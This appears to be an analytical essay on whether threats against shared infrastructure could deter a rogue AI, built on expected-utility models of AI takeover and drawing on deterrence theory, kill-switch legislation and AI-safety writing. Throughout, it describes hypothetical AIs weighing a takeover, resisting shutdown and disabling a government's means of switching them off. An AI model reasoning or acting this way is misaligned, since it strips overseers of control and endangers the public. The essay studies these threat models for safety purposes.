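# Which AI goals make an AI susceptible to threats against shared infrastructure

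## Threats, deterrence and the infrastructure that humans and AIs share

*Shared infrastructure* means the physical systems that both humans and AIs depend on, such as power grids, data centres, communication networks and computer chip factories. A government that feared a hostile AI might try to restrain it by threatening to destroy or disable some of these systems, reasoning that the AI would lose something too. Strategists have studied threats between states since the early nuclear age, and after 2001 many turned to threats against terrorist groups. An AI is a less familiar opponent whose goals need not resemble those of any person or government, and the effect of a threat depends on the goals of whoever receives it.

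Suppose an AI helps to run a country's payment network and could seize control of it, locking out the human operators. The government learns of the danger and publicly announces that it will shut down the power grid and the data centres if the AI tries. The shutdown would badly hurt the population. It might also spoil whatever the AI hoped to gain from the payment network, and the government is counting on that.

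### What the AI would weigh

In rational choice theory, an *agent* is anything that chooses actions according to how well they serve its goals. Economists and philosophers represent those goals with a *utility function*, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Because an agent rarely knows which outcome an action will bring, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. The sum is the action's *expected utility*, and a rational agent picks the action with the highest one. A utility function can describe an AI even if nobody programmed one into it, because the function describes a consistent pattern of choice. Saying that an AI "wants" something is shorthand for how highly it ranks that thing.

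Suppose the AI assigns a utility of 100 to holding the payment network with everything else intact, 40 to leaving things as they are, and 0 to a failed attempt, after which its operators would delete it. If it puts its chance of success at one half, an attempt has an expected utility of 50, so the AI tries. Now suppose the AI believes the government's threat of a shutdown. If the shutdown would cut the value of a successful seizure from 100 to 60, the expected utility of an attempt drops to 30, and the AI leaves the network alone. If the shutdown would cut that value only to 95, the expected utility is 47.5, and the AI still tries. The government makes the same threat with the same power to carry it out in both cases, so the different outcomes are due to the AI's goals. An agent is *deterrable* by a given credible threat if the threat would change its choice.

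The size of the loss depends partly on how the AI values the infrastructure. An agent places *terminal value* on something it wants for its own sake, and *instrumental value* on something it wants only as a means to something else. An AI whose goal was to keep a particular data centre running would place terminal value on that data centre. An AI whose goal was to prove theorems would place only instrumental value on it, as a place to compute, and would stop caring about it once it had another.

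In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein gives reasons to think that future AIs will be agents in this sense. Companies want autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work, and systems that learn from rewards can already plan sequences of actions well enough to beat humans at many games. Goldstein also repeats a well-known AI safety argument that power, autonomy and resources would help an AI with almost any goal. If so, most AIs would place at least instrumental value on electricity and computing. But an AI acquires its goals indirectly, through training, so a government may not know what numbers to put into a calculation like the one above.

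### Deterring an AI and disabling it

The political scientists Trager and Zagorcheva, who argued in *Deterring Terrorism* (2006) that states can deter many terrorists, define deterrence by two elements. The first is a threat or action meant to increase the losses an adversary expects from some behaviour, where the deterring side would itself inflict those losses in at least some circumstances. The second is an explicit or implied offer of a different outcome if the adversary refrains. In the payment-network case, the offer is that the power stays on. If an AI expects the government to shut down its data centres regardless of what the AI does, the threat gives it no reason to hold back.

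Deterrence depends on an offer of restraint as well as a threat, but the offer is easy to forget. Trager and Zagorcheva illustrate this with a Cold War example. Extra nuclear weapons may tempt their owner to strike first, which weakens its promise of restraint and gives the other side more reason to strike first itself. Analysts who consider only how severe and believable the threat is miss this danger and see the extra weapons as at worst harmless. The same could happen with AI if a government builds a faster and more thorough means of shutting AI systems down. Its threat would become more believable, but an AI would also have more reason to fear a shutdown that it had done nothing to provoke.

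*Deterrence by punishment* means threatening to harm something the adversary values if it acts. *Deterrence by denial* means discouraging the act by making it unlikely to succeed. Against terrorists, denial includes hardening targets and convincing the attackers that the state will make no concessions. Trager and Zagorcheva take the two terms from the Cold War theorist Glenn Snyder, who distinguished punishment, which mainly affects the costs an aggressor expects, from denial, which mainly affects its estimate of its chance of success. In the example, punishment lowers the value of a successful seizure from 100 to 60. Denial keeps the value at 100 but lowers the chance of success, say from 50% to 30%, through better access controls and manual overrides. Either way, the expected utility of an attempt falls to 30.

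Cutting power to all the data centres an AI runs in disables it, whatever it wants and whether or not anyone warned it. A threat to cut the power works only through what the AI wants and believes. A secret off switch therefore cannot deter an AI, even though it can disable it, because the AI doesn't know the switch exists. With a successful bluff, a government can deter an AI that it has no means of disabling.

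A single act, such as cutting the power, can serve several purposes, which is why people confuse them. If the AI knows that the government would cut the power before the AI could finish taking over the payment network, the threat deters by denial. If the AI expects to finish first and has copies running abroad, the blackout is a punishment, and how strongly it deters depends on how much the AI minds the loss.

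Recent proposals for an AI "kill switch" are plans to disable an AI. In July 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), it would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm. In late November the bill was still in committee. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) puts the penalties at up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. These penalties are deterrence by punishment, but they apply to companies, while the AI itself faces only being throttled, suspended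 or shut down.

In a speech recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), the British MP Alex Sobel proposed a last-resort power to shut down data centres and mentioned a takeover of the country's data centres among the dangers. The government opposed such a power in September, and the Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", as Lloyd reported in *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026). In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) find that neither federal nor state authorities in the United States could quickly and legally cut the power to an escaped AI. Such delays are a serious problem for anyone who wants to disable an AI, but they matter somewhat less for punishment, which can come after the act, so long as the AI believes that it will come.

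### The conditions for deterrence by punishment

Trager and Zagorcheva list what has to hold for deterrence by punishment to succeed. Applied to the payment network, their conditions are:

- The AI understands the threat.
- Costs and benefits have enough influence on the AI's decision.
- The government can put at risk something that the AI values.
- The AI values that thing more than what it expects to gain by acting.
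- The AI believes both the threat and the promise: that the government will carry out the shutdown if it acts, and will not if it refrains.

Deciding exactly what would trigger the shutdown may be harder than communicating the threat, since an AI able to plan the seizure of a payment network can surely understand a government's warning. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, lists seven conditions for deterrence, three of which concern the "red line" that triggers the response. The adversary must be unable to do the unwanted thing without crossing the line, and the deterring side must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. MIRI warns of adversaries that advance in small increments, so that no single step seems to justify a response. An AI could gain control of the payment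 network this way by acquiring one permission at a time, and few governments would black out a country in response to any one of them.

Deterrence requires that costs and benefits influence an actor's decisions, but not that the actor be perfectly rational. MIRI makes this point about states, and it also holds for AIs. A threat would not influence a system that followed a fixed rule regardless of the consequences.

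Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, names some targets that a state could threaten to influence a rival state's AI programme: the energy that data centres need, the data centres themselves, and access to advanced chips. The same targets exist when the adversary is an AI. But Lonergan stresses that a threat must change the adversary's own calculation, so the deterring side has to know what the adversary values. The AI must also value the target enough for its loss to outweigh the expected gain. Critics of using deterrence against terrorists have long objected that a sufficiently motivated group will accept a small chance of success and a large chance of punishment. Trager and Zagorcheva answer by sorting groups according to their goals and the strength of their motivation.

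A threat is credible only if the government can carry it out and would end up no worse off for doing so than if it had let the provocation pass. Trager and Zagorcheva judge the second condition over the long run, since deterrence often requires a short-term sacrifice. That condition is harder to meet for a threat against shared infrastructure than for most threats, because humans need the grid too.

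Trager and Zagorcheva draw a further requirement from these conditions, *preference overlap*, which means that both sides prefer some outcome to the one in which each does its worst to the other. Hostile sides can still meet this requirement unless their preferences are exactly opposite, in which case any arrangement that was better for the AI than a fight would be worse for the government.

Goldstein's model of war, which comes from the study of international relations, shows how the prospect of destruction creates a range of peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose an AI and humanity contest resources worth 1, each has an even chance of winning, and a war would destroy a fifth of the resources. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side, so both do better from any peaceful division that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6. If a war would destroy half the resources,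 the range widens to between 0.25 and 0.75.

This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to deter an AI, but the model measures everything in resources and counts whatever is destroyed as a loss to the winner. An AI with no use for the destroyed part would lose nothing. Goldstein acknowledges that AIs may place little value on physical resources or territory, and applies the model only to AIs of roughly human-level power, because a vastly stronger side loses less in a conflict.

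The best-known scheme for deterrence in AI policy is meant to deter governments, not AIs. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in 2025. Under it, states, chiefly the United States and China, deter one another from destabilising AI projects by threatening to sabotage them through covert interference, cyberattacks or, at the extreme, physical strikes. MIRI classes most of the scheme as denial, because the sabotage is meant to make the project fail, but sees it becoming punishment once the threats extend to assets unrelated to AI. Critics at RAND, an American research institute, called such threats coercive, and a later defence of the scheme, AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replies that they are self-defence. MAIM relies on governments caring about their projects and their security, which is a safe assumption, but this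 doesn't settle whether an AI would respond to a threat.

### What has to be known about the AI's goals

Some defence researchers doubt that deterrence would work on AIs. In *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) point out that deterrence relies on an adversary that perceives threats, weighs consequences and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment. They think an uncontrolled, self-preserving AI is unlikely to have those incentives. They add that economic sanctions, legal liability and even physical force may lose their effect once such an AI can replicate, manipulate information and secure its own computing and energy.

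The point about computing and energy is sound, because a blackout is much less of a threat to an AI with its own power supply. The point about incentives is less convincing. An AI that tries to preserve itself has something it does not want to lose, and it could hardly plan an escape without weighing the downsides. Generous and colleagues treat the rogue AI as a single kind of adversary, but the conditions for punishment could hold for one AI and not for an equally capable AI with different goals.

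A government considering the threat would need to know whether the AI values the grid and the data centres for themselves or only as means, whether it could replace them, and how much better it thinks the world would be if it succeeded. A shutdown might set its plans back by months or years, but that delay may matter little to a patient AI. Another AI might care only about something it can bring about before the power goes off, in which case the shutdown would come too late to take anything from it. An AI might also understand the threat, believe it, stand to lose a great deal, and still refuse to give in, because an agent that gives in to threats can expect to receive more of them.

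## When a threat changes an agent's choice

In the payment-network example, an attempt was worth 50 to the AI without a threat and 30 with a severe one, while keeping the status quo was worth 40. Replacing these numbers with symbols gives a condition for deterrence that applies to any agent that weighs outcomes by their probability, but not to one that refuses on principle to give in to threats.

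### The deterrence condition

Suppose an AI values complying at C, a successful attempt at S, and a failed attempt at 0. Let p be its estimate of the chance that an attempt succeeds. Without a threat, an attempt is worth p × S, so the AI makes the attempt if p is greater than C/S.

A threat to shut down infrastructure adds two quantities. The *loss share*, L, is the fraction of the value of a successful attempt that the AI would lose if the government carried out the threat. The *execution probability*, q, is the AI's estimate of the chance that the government would carry it out if the AI acted. Success is then worth S × (1 − L) with probability q and the full S otherwise, which averages out at S × (1 − qL). The threat deters the AI when complying is worth at least as much as an attempt:

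C ≥ p × S × (1 − qL)

L depends on what the AI wants the infrastructure for, how patient it is, and whether it cares about anything that happens after the shutdown. q depends largely on whether the AI believes the government would hurt its own population. For now, we take both as given.

In the payment-network case, p × S is 50 and C is 40, so the threat works if qL is at least 0.2. For example, a shutdown that would halve the network's value is enough to deter the AI if the AI thinks it at least 40% likely. Only the product of q and L matters, so a likely shutdown that would cause a small loss can deter the AI as well as an unlikely one that would cause a large loss.

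That AI was already fairly content, but another might have much more to gain, with a C of 10 and an S of 100. Without a threat, it acts if p exceeds 0.10. If it puts the chance of a shutdown at 0.9 and would lose 90% of the value of success in one, success is worth 100 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 19, and the AI acts only if p exceeds 10/19, or about 0.53. If it is equally sure of the shutdown but would lose only 10%, success is still worth 91 and the threshold is 0.11. Even if the government would black out the same cities in both cases, the threat barely changes the threshold of the AI that would lose only 10%.

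The threshold equals C/S divided by (1 − qL), so it rises faster as qL grows. A qL of 0.09 raises the threshold by a tenth, 0.5 doubles it, and 0.81 multiplies it by more than five. If this AI were certain of success, qL would have to reach 0.9 to stop it. Deterrence by denial instead lowers p, the AI's chance of success. Halving p discourages the AI as much as a threat with a qL of 0.5.

So far the threat has affected only the value of success, but a shutdown could also make failure worse. Let failure be worth F, and suppose that the shutdown would lower the value of success by X and the value of failure by Y. The general condition is:

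C ≥ p × (S − qX) + (1 − p) × (F − qY)

If the shutdown in the weak threat above (q = 0.9, L = 0.1) also lowered the value of failure from 0 to −20, the threshold would rise from 0.11 to 0.26. Making failure worse matters most to an AI with a low chance of success, because that AI is most likely to fail. At a 20% chance of success, the threat reduces the expected value of an attempt by 16.2, of which 1.8 comes from the lower value of success and 14.4 from the lower value of failure.

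If X and Y are both zero, the threat has no effect on the condition, however large q is. The scale of the destruction affects the condition only through what the AI would lose. A blackout could kill thousands of people and still leave X and Y at zero for an AI that had its own power supply and did not care about those people.

### Why satiable goals are easier to deter

The figures of 10 and 100 were utilities, but they could instead be units of a resource such as computing power. If an AI's utility rises in proportion to its resources, nothing changes. Such an AI is *risk-neutral* in resources, meaning that it values a gamble at its average result. A *satiable goal* is one that can be nearly satisfied with modest resources, so additional resources add little. An AI with such a goal is *risk-averse* in resources and will give up a chance at far more resources to be sure of having enough.

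The utility function ln(1 + x), where x is the amount of resources, is a simple model of a satiable goal. It gives 10 units a utility of 2.40 and 100 units a utility of 4.62, so ten times the resources bring less than twice the utility. The table shows the chance of success above which an AI acts if complying brings it 10 units, success brings 100, failure brings nothing and q is 0.9.

| How utility rises with resources | No threat | Shutdown would leave 90 of the 100 units | Shutdown would leave 10 of the 100 units |
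|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| As ln(1 + x) | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.92 |

Ten units give the satiable AI more than half the utility that 100 would, so it would risk them only if its odds of winning were better than even. Under the severe threat, winning would most likely leave it with the same 10 units it could have had by complying, so it would be risking everything for a small chance of getting more.

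The shutdown takes away 90 of 100 units, which removes 90% of the risk-neutral AI's utility but only 48% of the satiable AI's. A satiable goal still makes deterrence easier, mainly by bringing C closer to S, which leaves a smaller gap for the threat to close.

### An AI indifferent to humans

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, asked when an AI that neither valued nor hated humans would attack them. Steve Omohundro had expected AIs with almost any goal to have a drive to acquire resources. Shulman thought this drive was less dangerous in an AI that could plausibly, but not confidently, threaten humanity, because an AI that is less likely to win a conflict also has less reason to start one. In Shulman's account, the AI compares the expected utility of cooperation with that of aggression, counting both success and failure, as in the deterrence condition.

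In case nobody can build reliably safe AIs, Shulman suggested building ones that humans could satisfy with few resources. Humans could also credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what an AI gets from cooperating (C) and what it would get from successful aggression (S). A threat against infrastructure narrows that gap by lowering S, and a payment narrows it by raising C.

In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon described an AI that values copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number. If the maximum is small, the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth of the universe to a 10% chance of all of it, because a trillionth can hold that many copies. If the maximum number of copies would fill the universe, the AI prefers the gamble.

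A goal with a maximum can also make a threat useless. Suppose an AI's utility rises in proportion to resources up to 20 units and then stops rising. If complying brings 10 units, the AI acts when p exceeds 0.5. A shutdown that would destroy 80 of the 100 units it could seize would still leave it 20, so L is zero and the threshold stays at 0.5. The government would have to threaten to destroy more than 80 units for the threat to have any effect.

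The logarithm has no maximum, so a large enough prize can lead the AI to act on a small chance of success. If success brought 10²⁰ units instead of 100, its utility would be about 46, compared with 2.4 for complying, and the AI would act if its chance of success were slightly more than 5%. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Forethought, 2026) recommends training AIs towards a utility function with a ceiling, such as 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and utility can never exceed 1. Suppose an AI with this function has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will honour an offer of payment. Forethought calculates that about $394 would secure its cooperation, whereas a risk-neutral AI with the same chance of success would want more than half the universe. With the capped function, some offer will work as long as the AI thinks payment is more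 likely than a successful rebellion.

A threat against infrastructure would add very little to that offer. If a shutdown destroyed all but $1,000 of what the AI had seized, the AI would keep more than 99.99% of its utility. Forethought points out that extreme risk aversion also creates a danger, because an AI might choose a nearly certain $10 from theft over a likely but less certain $394 from cooperation. Poor odds of a full takeover would not deter a theft that small, since it is almost certain to succeed.

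*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubts that AIs will have satiable goals. A person's need for oxygen is satiable but their wish to improve the world is not, so their preferences as a whole are insatiable. Likewise, one open-ended goal is enough to make an AI with many goals insatiable. Even an AI that only wanted a particular car to be red might use resources without limit to make sure the car was red and prevent anyone from repainting it.

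An AI that always prefers more resources can still be deterred. The AI with the logarithmic goal always prefers more, but when the threat is severe, it refuses any gamble with less than a 92% chance of winning. If the car-painting AI is already 99.9% sure that the car is red, complying gives it at least 99.9% of the best possible outcome, so it would need to be almost certain of winning before it took any risk. The objection that an AI with satiable wishes would always want more is much stronger if it also has one wish whose value grows in proportion to resources. If the prize were large enough, that wish would outweigh all the satiable ones, and the AI would be about as hard to deter as a risk-neutral one.

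An AI that is indifferent to humans may still gain from cooperating with them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes a superintelligence that wants what humans produce. People who expect it to rob them will produce little, so a patient AI has reason to leave them enough to stay productive. An AI with no interest in anything humans hold would have little reason to steal. In the condition, the first AI has a high C and the second has a low S. Neither has to care about people, though an AI with no use for human labour would have less reason to hold back.

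### Carlsmith's account of going rogue

Joe Carlsmith (2025), in the second essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, analyses the incentives of an AI that could "go rogue", meaning that it seeks power in ways its developers did not intend. The AI must be able to plan, and it must care about consequences far enough ahead for the power to be of use. Its best rogue option must also look better to it than its best peaceful one. Carlsmith separates four attitudes that bear on that comparison:

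- *Non-rogue satisfaction* is how good the AI finds its best peaceful option. This is C.
- *Ambition* is how much the AI values the power it would end up with. This is S, which the threat reduces to S − qX.
- *Inhibition* is how much the AI dislikes what it would have to do to get there, such as lying or stealing. It is a further deduction from S.
- *Failure aversion* is how much the AI dislikes trying and failing. It sets F, the value of failure.

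Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. Her satisfaction depends on how much she likes her job and salary. Her ambition is how much she wants $10 million if she has to spend it on the run under a false name, and her inhibition includes her reluctance to lie and steal. Her aversion to failure depends on what kind of failure she expects, since a hack that fails unnoticed is much less frightening than arrest.

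Inhibition and failure aversion can make a threat far more effective. Suppose that the earlier AI, with a C of 10 and an S of 100, also dislikes lying, which takes 20 off the value of success, and that failure is worth −30. Without a threat, it now acts if p exceeds 0.36, up from 0.10. The weak threat, with q at 0.9 and L at 0.1, raises that threshold to 0.40. The severe threat, with L at 0.9, lowers the value of success to −1, so the AI would not act even if it were certain to succeed.

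Carlsmith also notes that power over a damaged world may be less attractive. An earlier version of the essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, compares being handed a flourishing kingdom with having to destroy the kingdom with nuclear weapons to rule it. Someone who wanted the first might not want the second. A government that threatens infrastructure tries to give an AI the same choice, except that the government would do the damage.

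Carlsmith thinks classic arguments about AI takeover focus on an AI so powerful that it would almost certainly win and could choose among many ways of winning. Such an AI can ignore how bad failure would be, and it can probably find a route that avoids whatever it dislikes doing, which leaves only ambition and satisfaction to compare. With p at 1, the basic condition becomes C ≥ S × (1 − qL), so a threat to spoil success can still deter an AI even when denial is hopeless. But an AI that powerful might also be able to prevent the shutdown, and would then put q close to zero.

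Carlsmith urges great care about using punishment to make failure worse for an AI, for both ethical and practical reasons. He gives more attention to improving the AI's peaceful option, which raises C without requiring anyone to destroy anything.

### Shifting goals and mistaken estimates

No real AI has a utility function as tidy as the ones above. Carlsmith assumes only that an AI gives more weight to more likely outcomes, not that its utilities are consistent. Forethought expects even loose approximations of the utility function it recommends to be useful. The exact thresholds therefore mean little for a real system, but the directions of the effects should hold for any AI that broadly weighs gains against risks.

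An AI whose goals shift between situations is a more serious problem. An AI that plays safe with small sums might gamble when it sees a chance to take control. Forethought reports early experiments in which the risk aversion language models had learned at low stakes carried over substantially, but imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes. Nobody can safely test the same models on a real opportunity to take over. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found that such training also made AIs favour immediate rewards more, and advises against relying on the method for safety until researchers understand these side effects. The number of copies also matters, because if a thousand copies of an AI judge their chances separately, the government has to deter even the most confident one.

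The p and q in the condition are the AI's beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose the severe threat has raised an AI's threshold to 0.53, and its real chance of success is 0.3. If it believes the chance is 0.6, it acts, probably fails, and leaves the government to decide whether to black out the country. If it believes the chance of a shutdown is 0.5 when it is really 0.9, its threshold is only 0.18, which is below its real chance of success. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* suggests that overconfidence may be common in today's AIs, which often attempt problems too ambitious for them to complete reliably in one go. This evidence is hard to interpret because an AI may lose very little by failing at an ordinary task. Still, a government can't assume that an AI will know when its chance of success is low.

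The odds also change over time. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that a deal with an AI bent on preserving itself would probably last only until the AI was able to take over. If an AI expects to grow stronger, part of what it gains by complying today is the chance to act later with better odds. This raises C for the moment, so a threat may appear to work very well just before it stops working. Even after years of good behaviour under a threat, a government would have learned little about what the AI would do once its odds had improved.

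### Punishment despite compliance

An AI also has to believe that complying will be worth C. Trager and Zagorcheva include the promise of restraint in their definition of deterrence, and a weak promise makes complying less valuable. Let r be the AI's estimate of the chance that the government will shut down the infrastructure even if the AI complies. Suppose a shutdown would take 90% of whatever the AI had, whether or not it complied. Complying is then worth 10 × (1 − 0.9r) instead of 10.

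Under the severe threat, with q and L both at 0.9, the AI acts if p exceeds 0.53 when r is zero. The threshold falls to 0.43 when r is 0.2 and to 0.29 when r is 0.5. When r is 0.9, the AI expects a shutdown to be equally likely whether or not it acts, and the threshold is 0.10, the same as with no threat. If the government's response to a compliant AI would instead be to delete it, so that it lost everything, an r of 0.9 lowers the threshold to 0.05, which makes the AI more willing to act than it would be with no threat.

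Even a small risk of shutdown can make an AI rebel if the risk recurs in every period. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns one unit of reward per period and values a reward 1% less for each period of delay. An immediate takeover is worth 99 units minus any losses from the takeover. If humans never shut the AI down, cooperation is worth 100 units, so it does not rebel. If there is a 1% chance of permanent shutdown in each period, cooperation is worth about 50 units, so the AI rebels if its losses from takeover would be below about 49. The model assumes that takeover always succeeds, which makes rebellion look more attractive than it would usually be. If failure were worth nothing and takeover involved no other losses, an AI facing the 1% risk would need a chance of success above 51% to rebel.

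Economists have studied the same problem in criminal law, where the state sometimes punishes innocent people. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* traces the basic model to Gary Becker in 1968 and the addition of wrongful convictions to Harris in 1970. In the standard version, convicting an innocent person weakens deterrence exactly as much as acquitting a guilty one. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) show that the two errors are not equivalent when people are not risk-neutral. For example, a penalty of 9 units would lower the logarithmic AI's utility by about 1.7 if it had complied and held 10 units, but by only about 0.09 if it had won and held 100. Wrongly punishing a satiable AI could therefore weaken deterrence far more than letting a guilty one off.

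*Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?* (Lando 2006) disputes the traditional view that wrongful conviction always weakens deterrence. People risk being convicted of someone else's crime whether or not they commit one themselves. Lando concludes that convicting the wrong person has only a small effect on deterrence, which could be positive or negative. Threats against shared infrastructure can also punish the innocent, because a blackout in response to one AI would hit every other AI on the same grid. But Lando's reasoning depends on the offender still facing the risk of wrongful punishment after the crime. An AI that seized control of the grid would no longer have to fear that someone else would switch it off, so the risk of wrongful shutdown could give it a reason to seize control.

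In Trager and Zagorcheva's Cold War example, extra weapons weakened a promise of restraint. The political scientist Pauly calls this problem the "assurance dilemma" in *The Art of Coercion* (2025). He reports that strong states succeed at coercion only about a third of the time, and argues that it often fails because the targets expect punishment even if they comply. He studies efforts to stop South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that the credibility of a promise not to punish a target that complies depends on the coercer's power and its reputation for restraint.

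For an AI, the outcome of this dilemma depends on how much q rises compared with r. Suppose a faster means of shutdown raises the AI's estimate of q from 0.5 to 0.9 while L stays at 0.9. If r stays at zero, the threshold rises from 0.18 to 0.53. If the new system also raises the AI's estimate of r to 0.5, the threshold rises only to 0.29. If r reaches 0.75, the threshold falls to 0.17, and the government's spending has made the AI slightly harder to deter.

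Reassuring an AI may be harder than reassuring a foreign government, because developers control most of what an AI sees and can test it with fake offers. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* adds that an AI could reasonably suspect its developers of planting any of its beliefs, including the belief that they keep their promises. Forethought proposes that developers pay their AIs, build a public record of doing so, and keep certain channels free of fake offers. Salamon observed that small promises that humans can keep quickly are easier to trust than large ones. This favours AIs with satiable goals, since a promise big enough to satisfy a risk-neutral AI may be too big for it to believe.

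## Valuing infrastructure for itself or only as a means

L, the share of a successful attempt's value that a shutdown would destroy, depends largely on whether and why the AI values the infrastructure. An AI may value a power grid for its own sake, value it only for the electricity, have no use for it, or want it gone.

### Four relations to the same grid

An AI that wanted human civilisation to keep running would place terminal value on something that needs power, so a blackout would be a loss to it even if its own computers had a separate supply. Developers train many AIs with numerical rewards for good results, and such an AI might come to place terminal value on something much narrower, such as one particular machine continuing to record high rewards. If the shutdown would stop that machine for good, none of the AI's success would remain, and L would be 1.

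The paperclip maximiser, a stock example in AI safety, is an AI that wants there to be as many paperclips as possible. It values electricity only as a means of making them. If the grid were shut down, it would lose either the value of the paperclips it could no longer make or the value of the resources needed to rebuild the grid, whichever is smaller. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to it. Without a grid it could make only a tenth as many paperclips, a loss of 90, but it could rebuild the grid at a loss of 30. L is then 0.3 rather than 0.9.

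If an AI has its own power supply and doesn't care about anyone on the public grid, L is zero. L is negative if the AI would gain from a shutdown. An AI whose task was to restore wild rivers might come to want every dam and factory gone, and a permanent shutdown would partly achieve that. An AI with no objection to electricity can also gain, for example if it has its own generators and its rivals run in public data centres.

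The table compares the four relations using the general form of the deterrence condition. It assumes that complying is worth 10, success 100 and failure 0. It also assumes that the AI estimates a 0.9 chance (q) that the government will carry out the threat.

| The AI's relation to the infrastructure | Effect of a shutdown on the value of success | Effect on the value of failure | The AI acts if its chance of success exceeds |
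|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal value | −50 | −50 | 0.55 |
| Instrumental value | −50 | 0 | 0.18 |
| No value | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Negative value | +50 | +50 | Any chance, even zero |

The first two AIs lose equally from a shutdown if their attempts succeed, but the threat affects the first much more. If an attempt fails, the operators delete the AI, and it no longer needs electricity. An AI that wanted civilisation to run still loses something from the shutdown, provided it cares about what happens after its deletion.

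The AI in the last row expects to gain 0.9 × 50 = 45 from the shutdown, more than the 10 it gets by complying, so it would make a hopeless attempt just to provoke the government into carrying it out. A government facing such an AI would do better not to mention a shutdown.

### Hard cases

Suppose an AI's only goal is for one server to survive, and the server sits in a bunker with its own generator. A national blackout would not immediately harm the server, but it would eventually need more fuel and new disks, which nobody would deliver without a working economy. The AI therefore values the server terminally and the rest of the infrastructure instrumentally, as a means of preserving the server. L depends on how long the AI wants the server to last and how long the supplies in the bunker would last.

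The government could threaten the server itself, but this would work only if the AI thought people could still reach the bunker after losing control of everything else. The threat might also be unnecessary. If people leave the server alone, complying might be worth 99 to this AI and a takeover 100, so it would attempt a takeover only if it were more than 99% sure of success. A threat can hardly improve on that. A believable promise to protect the server would deter this AI better than a threat to destroy it, because a threat gives the AI reason to see people as the main danger to the one thing it cares about. If it came to think there was a 40% chance that people would destroy the server anyway, complying would be worth about 59. If it also expected victory to put the server out of their reach, it would attempt a takeover at any chance of success above 59%.

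An AI might instead have a terminal goal of keeping the grid running without interruption, perhaps because its developers trained it to prevent power cuts. A threat to destroy the grid would then threaten what it values most. But this AI would also have an unusually good reason to take control of the grid away from people, since they might switch it off. Before making any open move, it would try to lower q by disabling the government's means of carrying out the threat, and a high L doesn't help much if the AI can bring q close to zero.

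The same AI can also value some parts of the infrastructure more than others. It might need the chip factories, have no use for household electricity, and want a rival's data centre gone. A threat to shut down everything would then include losses it doesn't mind and one it would welcome. A threat against only the chip factories would deter it more and hurt fewer people.

### Deterrable AIs and dangerous AIs

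A threat to black out cities has the most effect on AIs that care about the people living there, but those AIs are unlikely to attack people anyway. Saklakov represents an aligned AI, meaning one whose goals fit human values, by subtracting a very large amount from its payoff if it confronts humans. The AI then stays peaceful whether or not anyone threatens it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models an AI's payoff as a weighted average of its own goal and human welfare. As the weight on human welfare increases, the AI loses more from a blackout and gains less by taking resources from people.

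Some AIs are exceptions because they are both open to threats and dangerous. One is the AI that wants an uninterrupted grid, which cares about infrastructure and not about people. Another is an AI that wants civilisation to continue but thinks humans are running it badly. It might believe that it could prevent a nuclear war by taking charge, but a large blackout could still damage the civilisation it wants to preserve.

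At the other extreme, an AI that needs nothing from humans cannot lose much to a shutdown, but it may not gain much from an attack either. Mohseni cites a 2024 argument by Barnett that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. The argument is plausible for an AI with modest wants, but weaker for one that always wants more land and energy or fears that people will build a rival.

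The remaining AIs want a great deal, care little about people and still need the grid. That dependence already restrains them somewhat, even without a government's threat. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that an AI that killed everyone today would be committing suicide, because nobody would be left to run the power plants. But an AI could seize control and keep the workers at their posts. The power would then stay on unless someone deliberately cut it, so a threat to cut it gives the AI another reason to hold back, but only while the AI needs the shared infrastructure.

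### What AIs would have to maintain and replace

A *self-sufficient AI* population could maintain and reproduce itself with no human labour. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) proposed this as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence", which people define in many ways. Cotra's test, given in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, is whether the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The population includes the chips, power plants and factories as well as the software. An AI that could run a power plant would not count if people were still running all the power plants.

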